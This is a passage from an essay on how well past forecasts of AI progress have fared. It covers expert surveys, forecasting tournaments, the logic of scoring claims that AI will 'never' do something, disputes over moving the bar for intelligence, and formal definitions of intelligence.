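Forecasts about particular tasks are more useful for scoring because they may already have proved too early or too late. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median answers with what had happened by June 2023.

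The researchers had done well. They had predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it could do so that year. He counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, which was too early, and to write simple Python programs by 2026, which was five years too late. The only result outside their 90 percent confidence range was for the video game Angry Birds, where they had been almost sure that AI would by then be the best player.

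They were much less accurate about mathematics. Their median date for AI to prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals was 2066. AI has since solved famous problems that had been open for decades, so that date was about forty years too late. They predicted that AI would write a *New York Times* bestselling novel in 2046, and it had not done so when Alexander wrote.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by June 2023, all of them earlier than the new group had predicted. But the group's median dates were all 2024 or later, so none of them could yet have proved too early.

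Two other details are harder to excuse: eight of the nine results fell outside the 90 percent confidence range, and the researchers gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they predicted that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, a level a program had reached in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

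Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable more than they choose a date. They might say "six years" for a task that seems hard but feasible, whenever they are asked. If AI then does the task in 2023, the forecast from 2016 looks accurate and the one from 2022 does not, although both came from the same reasoning. Between the surveys, the predicted dates should have moved six years later if researchers were naming a fixed number of years, and not at all if they were naming fixed dates. The median change was three years, which partly supports him and suggests that the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was probably partly luck.

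The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question.

### Tournaments and yearly forecasts

AI researchers may not be good at forecasting. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested this by including skilled forecasters. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" worked on the same questions for four months. The superforecasters had excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants argued in teams, recorded their reasons, and had incentives to be accurate.

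The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known so far. Four of these were about specific AI achievements. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
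| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things happen, so a low probability is not always a mistake. The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them. Still, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

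The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not just cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

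The participants' long-term forecasts deserve less trust. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year was 3.8 percent for the period before 2070, but only 3 percent for the period up to 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The next big test of the forecasts will come in 2030. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance. AI experts gave it 9 percent, but only five of them answered.

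Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

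| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
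| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two starting values are ranges because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, around the time of the survey.

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the five tests, somewhat too optimistic about one, and too pessimistic about two. Their worst miss was AI companies' revenue. Even those who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how fast it would grow. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and that the true one was about $6.4 billion. But if they had known this and assumed that revenue would triple, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

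People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear link to opinions about long-term risks. A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 to believe.

Forecasts for 2026 are also starting to look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. One was for AI's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete with 80 percent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.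 On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With over seven months left in the year, the record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the experts expected for the whole period.

### Predictions that people volunteer

Unlike panel forecasts, most predictions the public hears are volunteered. Each year the blogger jessicata collects some of these and scores the ones that have come due. Of eleven predictions about 2025, eight overestimated what AI would do or how soon. One person wrote that the AI agent Manus needed only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. jessicata scored this as false, though readers disagreed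 about what he meant.

The scorer warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. AI Impacts found the same bias in the older predictions, and it explains how people who volunteer predictions can be too early while panels are too late.

Of the other three predictions, one was partly right. Jessicata's own prediction, about a word puzzle that AI unexpectedly learned to solve, was too pessimistic. Only Gary Marcus's prediction was plainly correct. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have a list of difficult tasks for AI, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

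Marcus deserves credit for making a claim that people could check. But a prediction that something hard won't happen within a year is fairly easy to get right, for the same reason that the formula that assumed no change did well in the tournament. We can infer little from his success about whether AI will do the same tasks in five years. For 2026, he predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product".

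Rodney Brooks, another sceptic willing to be specific, began publishing dated predictions and grading them every year. But in an earlier essay on why AI forecasts go wrong, Brooks (2017) mostly made other kinds of claims. He wrote that AGI was possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits thought, which can't be scored because it has no date. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This was a claim about 2017 rather than a prediction, so it could have been right even though AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

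Brooks attacked one forecast that included a date. A news story had claimed that robots would reduce the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. Brooks called this ludicrous because no robots were doing such work at the time. The earliest date in the forecast is 2027.

In his essay, he also endorses the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this well so far, but forecasts about AI's abilities fit it badly. Simon, Good and Minsky expected too much of AI over several decades, while the 2022 panels expected too little over just a few years.

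### The count so far

None of these studies gives a failure rate for claims that AI will never do something. Armstrong and Sotala collected claims that AI is impossible but did not score them. The failed claims about chess, Go and writing are well-known cases rather than a systematic sample, so they don't show how often such claims fail.

In the table below, "too early" means AI took longer than the forecaster expected or did less by the stated time, and "too late" means the opposite. Predictions that were about right or not yet due are in neither column. The rows cover different kinds of prediction, so adding them up would not be meaningful.

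| Kind of prediction | Number | Too early | Too late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates for human-level or superhuman AI from Simon, Good and Minsky, 1959–1970 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Muehlhauser |
| Dates for human-level AI in the survey of 1972 | 67 people | 59% | Not yet possible | Michie; Muehlhauser |
| Published dates for human-level AI, scored in 2012 | 95 | 15 | Not yet possible | Armstrong and Sotala |
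| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Big Technology |
| Milestones in the 2016 survey, scored in 2023 | 32 | 6 | 6 | Alexander |
| Milestones in the 2022 survey, scored in 2023 | 32 | Not yet possible | 9 | Alexander |
| AI achievements in the 2022 tournament | 4 | 0 | 4 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Test scores for the end of 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Volunteered predictions about 2025 | 11 | 8 | 1 | jessicata |
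| Never claims | No systematic sample | Unknown | Unknown | None |

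## What follows from the failed predictions, and what does not

Even a complete list of never claims would give a misleading failure rate, because such claims can be proved wrong but not right. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of observations can verify a universal statement, such as "No machine will ever beat the world chess champion", but a single genuine counterexample refutes it.

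### Why every settled never claim is a failure

Suppose people have made 100 claims that machines will never do a particular thing, and that 40 of these claims are true and 60 are false. Suppose also that machines have so far done 30 of the things that the false claims ruled out.

| Claims | Number | What an observer can see today |
|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | Still open |
| False, and a machine has refuted them | 30 | Settled as failures |
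| False, but no machine has refuted them yet | 30 | Still open |

Suppose 60 of 100 claims about the limits of AI are false, but only 30 claims have been settled so far, all of them as failures. Counting only the settled claims gives a failure rate of 100 percent, though the true rate is 60 percent. Because nobody can yet tell which of the 70 open claims are true, the 30 failures show only that at least 30 percent of the claims are false.

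Suppose instead that 95 of the claims are true and machines have refuted the other five. The failure rate among settled claims is still 100 percent. It would be the same whether sceptics were usually wrong or almost always right, so it isn't evidence for either. The minimum of 30 percent is informative, but calculating it requires the whole list of claims, including the forgotten ones.

In medical research, later studies can either confirm or contradict a finding. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, discusses John Ioannidis's study of highly cited medical findings. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16 percent of the findings and shrank the claimed effect by more than half in another 16 percent. Nobody had retested 24 percent. Of the retested findings, about 41 percent failed in one of these two ways. This failure rate is informative because the other 59 percent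 could also have failed but held up when retested.

A claim that AI will never do something can be confirmed only by a proof. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved one narrow claim of this kind, that any digital computer must fail on some questions about what other computers will do, but nobody has proved that computers can't write novels.

A fairer way to score the rest is to check the dated claims that each "never" claim implies, since those can turn out right. When Smyslov said in 1963 that a machine could never play better chess than a man, he implied that none would do so within 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. He was right about the first three periods, but a tally of refuted "never" claims leaves that out.

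### Famous errors and the wrong reference class

People also remember some failures much better than others. Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer, said in 1957 that a manned voyage to the Moon would "never occur". Big Think's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future* quotes him because astronauts landed there 12 years later, and hardly anyone would repeat the remark if they hadn't.

The selection can happen even within one sentence. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know anything of the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies, and still less about any creatures living on them. The spectroscope later let astronomers determine the composition of stars from their light, and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made Comte's error famous in a 1962 essay, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. Nobody has found such creatures, so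 the second half of Comte's claim has not been refuted, but it doesn't count as a success for him either, since someone may still find them.

Even a perfect sample of old claims wouldn't show whether new claims resemble them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the pessimistic induction, which is similar to the track-record argument. According to the pessimistic induction, most successful scientific theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's are probably false too. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare this to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the first urn only if both urns have the same mix, and past theories may have included a larger share of false ones than today's do.

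Past claims about AI may differ from present ones in a similar way. Most of the famous failures concerned a single task, often one with clear rules, while human-level AI requires many abilities at once. Suppose it takes 20 abilities, and each has a 90 percent chance of being within reach of machines. If the 20 are independent, the chance that all of them are within reach is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If either all of them are within reach or none are, the chance remains 90 percent. In reality, the abilities are probably partly linked. Language models learned to write essays, translate and program through much the same training, which suggests that many abilities are. But a high failure rate for claims about single tasks doesn't carry over to claims about human-level AI without some argument that the abilities are linked.

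Ruhmkorff describes another way in which a simple count can mislead. The detective Hercule Poirot knows that somebody committed the murder he is investigating, so each alibi makes the remaining suspects look guiltier. If the first five suspects have alibis, he doesn't infer that the sixth is innocent too. A sceptic could argue likewise that, now that machines can play chess and Go and write fluent prose, their limit must be among the abilities that are left. But Poirot has a body as evidence of the murder, and nobody has comparable evidence that machines have a limit at all.

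The following example adapts Ruhmkorff's arithmetic for a leaking urn. Suppose there are 100 abilities and a 90 percent chance that exactly one of them is a barrier, meaning one that machines can never master. If each is equally likely to be the barrier, any given ability has a 0.9 percent chance of being it. After machines have mastered 90 abilities, the chance that there is a barrier has fallen from 90 to 47 percent, but the chance that any given one of the remaining ten is the barrier has risen from 0.9 to 4.7 percent. Real successes should shift these odds less, because machines tend to master the easier abilities first, and those were never the most likely barriers.

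### How much a sceptic's "never" is worth

These objections do not refute a narrower version of the track-record argument, that sceptics' statements provide little information. This can be true even if many of their claims are correct.

Take 200 tasks that no machine has done yet, 100 of them possible for machines and 100 impossible. A task picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being possible. Suppose sceptics say "never" of 90 of the impossible tasks and 60 of the possible ones. They have then made 150 never claims, 60 of them about possible tasks, so hearing "never" lowers the chance that a task is possible from 50 to 40 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

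P(possible, given "never") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4

These sceptics wrongly dismiss most of the possible tasks, and their opinion is still worth something.

If they say "never" equally often about possible and impossible tasks, for example about 75 of each, the chance that such a task is possible stays at 50 percent. Their opinion is then worthless, but that doesn't make the task any more likely to be possible. The online essay *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* makes this point about claims that people make whether or not they are true. Learning that a claim is of this type can cancel the weight a listener had given it, which returns the listener to the starting probability but no further.

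To get past it, sceptics would have to say "never" more often of possible tasks than of impossible ones. If the two rates in the example were swapped, the chance would rise to 60 percent. Sceptics might behave this way, because people seldom bother to declare a task impossible until someone is trying to do it, and engineers usually try things that look feasible. But nobody has measured whether they do.

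The failed predictions about chess, Go and writing show that sceptics often said machines would never do tasks that turned out to be possible. History can't show how often sceptics say the same about impossible tasks, because measuring that would require a list of things machines can never do, and what belongs on that list is in dispute.

The starting probability matters even more. With the original rates, "never" lowers a 90 percent chance to 86 percent and a 10 percent chance to 7 percent, so two people who agree on how reliable sceptics are can still end up at 86 and 7 percent. Magnus and Callender think the dispute over science's track record is fruitless for this reason, since it depends on a base rate that neither side can establish. They recommend giving up "wholesale" arguments about all of science and looking at the evidence for particular theories.

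### Mistakes that the failed claims share

The record of failed predictions can still help in judging particular claims. Ruhmkorff argues that an inference from past failures is more convincing when someone has identified what caused them. For example, Ioannidis found that later research had contradicted five of six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random. That is a reason to doubt a new study with the same flaw, but not a randomised one. The strongest form of the track-record argument likewise judges a claim that AI will never do something by whether it shares the flaws of earlier failed claims, in which three mistakes recur.

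One mistake is to judge all machines by the machines of the day. Turing described it in 1950, when he replied to people who accept that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He wrote that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from experience. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly, limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

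He also thought that many of the limits came from the tiny storage of existing machines. Until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits had been very rare. To him, complaining that a machine can't behave in varied ways was just another way of saying that it can't store much. That was too simple, since computers gained enormous storage long before they could hold a conversation. But he was right that the observers had mistaken a temporary shortage for a permanent feature. *Scientific American* made the same mistake about cars in 1909, when, as Big Think recounts, it suggested that the automobile had practically reached its limit because the past year had brought no radical improvements.

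The second mistake is to assume that a machine must work as people do. Dreyfus and Hofstadter both made this mistake about chess. More generally, people consider one way to achieve a result, find that it won't work, and conclude that the result is impossible. Clarke gives an example from physics. As late as 1940, he writes, almost all scientists would have laughed at the idea of releasing nuclear energy by bringing two pieces of metal together, as the Hiroshima bomb later did with uranium. Those who thought the energy could be released at all imagined complicated electrical machinery.

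The third mistake is to treat success at one task as proof of general intelligence. Kasparov thought that a machine able to beat him would need the imagination to write novels. The assumption works fairly well for people, because those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that IQ tests often predict academic and career success in high-income countries, but that AI's abilities aren't correlated in the same way. This mistake can also make people too optimistic, if they see a model pass a hard exam and conclude that it could do the job of a person who passed.

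Each mistake suggests a question about any new claim that AI will never do something. Would the reason still hold for a machine with a million times the capacity, or one built on a different principle? Does it rule out every way of doing the task, or only the way humans do it? Does the task need all the abilities a person would use?

The claim that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine holds up well against these questions because it rests on the conservation of energy, which applies to every machine, however it works. But a sound law isn't always enough. Clarke imagines telling a physicist in 1890 that two pieces of a certain metal, brought together, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. The physicist would object that energy has to come from somewhere, and would go through chemical reactions, batteries, springs and flywheels to show that none could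 supply so much. The physicist would be applying a correct law to an incomplete list of energy sources. A claim that something will never happen, when based on a law of nature, is therefore only as good as the premises that connect the law to the case.

Many negative statements about AI are not claims about what it will never do, so the questions don't apply to them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), write that language models lack persistent goals and depend heavily on people to frame tasks and correct the results. Only measurements of current models can test that claim. A reader who concluded from it that language models will never have persistent goals would make the mistake that Turing described.

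There is also a selection problem, because these mistakes come from studying claims that failed. Nobody has checked how often the same reasoning led to correct predictions, though it sometimes did. Levy, for example, judged chess programs largely by the lack of new ideas in the programs of his day, and he won his ten-year bet. Today's machines are a decent guide to next year's but a poor guide to what machines can ever do, so the mistakes are a strong reason to doubt predictions of "never" and a much weaker reason to doubt predictions of "not within five years".

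### Clarke's first law

Clarke drew a broader conclusion from his examples. In his first law, he wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong".

Clarke's first law would look true even if scientists were guessing. Building something confirms the claim that it is possible and refutes the claim that it is impossible. If nobody has built it yet, that settles neither claim, because someone still might. So the only settled predictions are those where a scientist said "possible" and was right, or said "impossible" and was wrong.

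The law also needs exceptions. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* quotes a corollary that Isaac Asimov, another science-fiction writer, proposed in a 1977 article about pseudoscience. Asimov wrote that when the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all. He was thinking of different cases, in which experts dismiss an idea and it stays dismissed. A rule whose answer depends on which cases its author has in mind can't do much to settle a new one.

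Clarke's explanation of the errors is more useful than his law. He separates failures of nerve, where the critic has the necessary facts but won't follow them to their conclusion, from failures of imagination, where the vital facts are still undiscovered. His example of the first is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Comte's mistake about the spectroscope is an example of the second. People can look for failures of nerve today by asking what would follow if known methods kept improving, but they can only allow for failures of imagination by leaving some probability for discoveries not yet made. Clarke goes too far when he says that such breakthroughs "can never be anticipated". This is also a claim that something can never be done, and I. J. Good came close to refuting it in 1965 when he suggested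 a learning program for Go.

### Moving the bar

AI enthusiasts often complain that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. In *Scientific American*'s *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), a friend of the writer says that people from 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The article says that chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory. Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the complaint more sharply in a *Nature* essay, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026). They say that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" express dogmatic scepticism and are not compelling scientific theories.

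Critics can reply that a success sometimes shows the test was poor. Anyone who used chess as a test of intelligence assumed that only an intelligent machine could win. When Deep Blue won, they could conclude either that it was intelligent or that their assumption was false. They had good reason to conclude that the assumption was false, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded even with new photographs, but we need not conclude that they understood what they saw as a person would.

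This defence can be abused, because a critic could use it after every success. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, uses a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to separate legitimate uses from abuses. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton's laws proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. An observer then found Neptune there. Earlier astronomers had protected the idea that the Earth was the centre of the universe by adding more and more circles to the planets' paths. These additions fitted the old data but predicted nothing new. To change the standard legitimately, a critic has to say in advance what a machine with the missing ability should be able to do.

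The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. In 2019 the best models scored around 5 percent on the first version, while people got nearly everything right. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024. A second version came out in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third, released in March 2026, tests exploration and planning in interactive settings. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on it, though that model is no longer among the strongest.

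This is a fair way to raise the standard, since anyone can check the result. But designers build each new version around things that current models do badly, so a low initial score partly reflects the design and is weak evidence of a lasting barrier. How long the gap lasts is better evidence. It closed in about five years on the first version and about one year on the second, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

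People who think AI has arrived sometimes move the bar too, by lowering it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and that others later weakened it to high test scores or a large share of economically useful work. Chen and colleagues at least state their levels openly. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists them as ordinary conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have met the first two and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

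Neither side's revisions change whether its original claims were right. If someone said that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion, that prediction failed, even if chess turned out to be a bad test of intelligence. A critic who then proposes a better test has made a new claim, which may be right. But each time a critic's claim fails and the critic makes another based on the same reasoning, that reasoning deserves less trust.

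### Whether the optimists' failures cancel the sceptics'

Optimistic predictions have the same problems of selection and shared mistakes. Big Think pairs de Forest's remark about the Moon with a study that *Time* magazine described in 1966, in which 82 scientists agreed that there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. An undated prediction that AI will reach human level is also one-sided, because it can be proved right but never wrong.

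Turing made a forecast in the same paper that criticised the sceptics. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for around a billion digits could play his imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. By 2000 ordinary computers had the storage, but nobody knew how to write the program. Turing was right that small storage limited machines, but he underestimated what else they lacked. Scientific American dates the first decisive pass to 2025, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

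Like the sceptics, an earlier group of optimists judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this seemed reasonable because computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before, so there was no obvious reason to think that understanding English, which any child can do, would be much harder. The chess sceptics reasoned in the same way when they expected chess to be nearly impossible for machines because it demands so much of people.

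Big Think concludes from errors in both directions that "nobody has ever really known anything about the future". That goes too far, because forecasters have come close on some AI test scores a year ahead. It also treats the two kinds of error as if they cancelled each other out, when a failed claim of "never" is mostly a mistake about whether machines can do something and a failed arrival forecast is mostly a mistake about when they will. In 1958, "within ten years" and "never" were both wrong answers to when a computer would become chess champion, and "within forty years" would have been right.

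The two records interact a little. Suppose someone gives an ability a 30 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, a 50 percent chance of arriving later, and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. If 20 years pass without it, the chance of "never" rises to 20/70, or about 29 percent. So the failure of the early forecasts of human-level AI was a good reason to take "never" somewhat more seriously, and later successes at tasks that were supposed to be out of reach are a reason to take it less seriously again. The two effects need not be equal, and after both of them the most likely outcome can still be that human-level AI arrives later than the optimists predicted.

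Dreyfus himself had used a track-record argument against the optimists in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues describe the pattern he saw in AI research, in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He was right to expect more disappointment, and his judgement proved better than that of the much better qualified Dartmouth group. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, and a record of missed dates could not support that. People make the same mistake in the opposite direction when they conclude that human-level AI must be only a few years away because predictions of "never" have failed.

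## Whether a machine can be built without a theory of intelligence

People who make the no-theory argument often rely on a stronger claim about engineering, that it is impossible to build something nobody understands. If that is true, past predictions and present trends hardly matter, because human-level AI cannot arrive until somebody has explained intelligence.

Thermodynamics is an example of how a theory can help engineers. They can use it to define a heat engine's efficiency (the share of the heat that it turns into work), explain where the rest of the heat goes, and calculate a limit on efficiency before they build anything. No heat engine can be more efficient than 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 450 kelvin (177 °C) and a condenser at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the limit is 1 − 300/450, or 33 percent. A comprehensive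 theory of intelligence would let engineers define, explain and predict intelligence in the same way, but the best-known candidates help mainly with the definition.

### Definitions that give a score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went through psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game, and it includes a reward that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formula:

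Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
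| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |

If there are only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.116. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one scores 0.094, because the simple environment counts four times as much.

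Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent people favour simple explanations. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical substitute. A bigger problem for a builder is that the formula depends only on the rewards an agent earns, whether the agent is a computer program or a person pushing buttons. Legg and Hutter intended this, since they treat intelligence as the effect of abilities like reasoning and planning, whatever those abilities are. Hutter had also described an ideal agent, AIXI, that is provably optimal in a certain sense, but no real computer could run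 it.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some weights, a task contributes this much to a learner's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

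Priors are the relevant knowledge a learner starts with. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the test requires more than the practice did. If two learners with priors of 0.2 both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the one that needs 0.2 units of experience scores 1.25. The one that needs 0.8 units scores 0.5. A program that starts with all the answers scores close to zero however well it performs, though it could score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

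Chollet offers this definition as a target for researchers, not as the only correct one. He suggests that they could build an intelligent system by searching for designs that score highly. The score would tell them when a design had improved, but they would still have to find the improvement. The latest version of his test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reduces efficiency to the number of moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment, compared with the number people need. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this family may measure skill at one class of puzzle.

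In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities, with each ability worth up to 10 percent.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
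|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are old now, but the table is a good guide to where they fell short. The total is less helpful, because a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 percent even if it forgot each day's work by the next morning.

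Despite its name, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't explain what produces these abilities either. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of work on test results, by looking at which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory can help a developer notice that a model lacks long-term memory, but not work out how to add it.

### A theory of learning

A theory of how neural networks learn would be more useful to builders, and researchers have parts of one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that understanding is still "primitive" and that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error. But they describe simplified networks that mathematicians can analyse completely, and regularities that hold across many kinds of network.

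One of these regularities concerns the size of the steps in training. A training program reduces a network's errors by changing its weights a little at a time, like a walker going downhill in fog. In a simple valley with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the walker's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the walker overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far from it. With c = 25, the factor is −1.5, so every step takes the walker farther away. The walker starts moving away when c exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

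A steeper valley should therefore make training fail. But in experiments, the curvature often climbs to about 2/η during training and then stays near it. Theorists have shown that this happens because overshooting pushes the network back towards flatter ground, and their calculations closely match what networks do.

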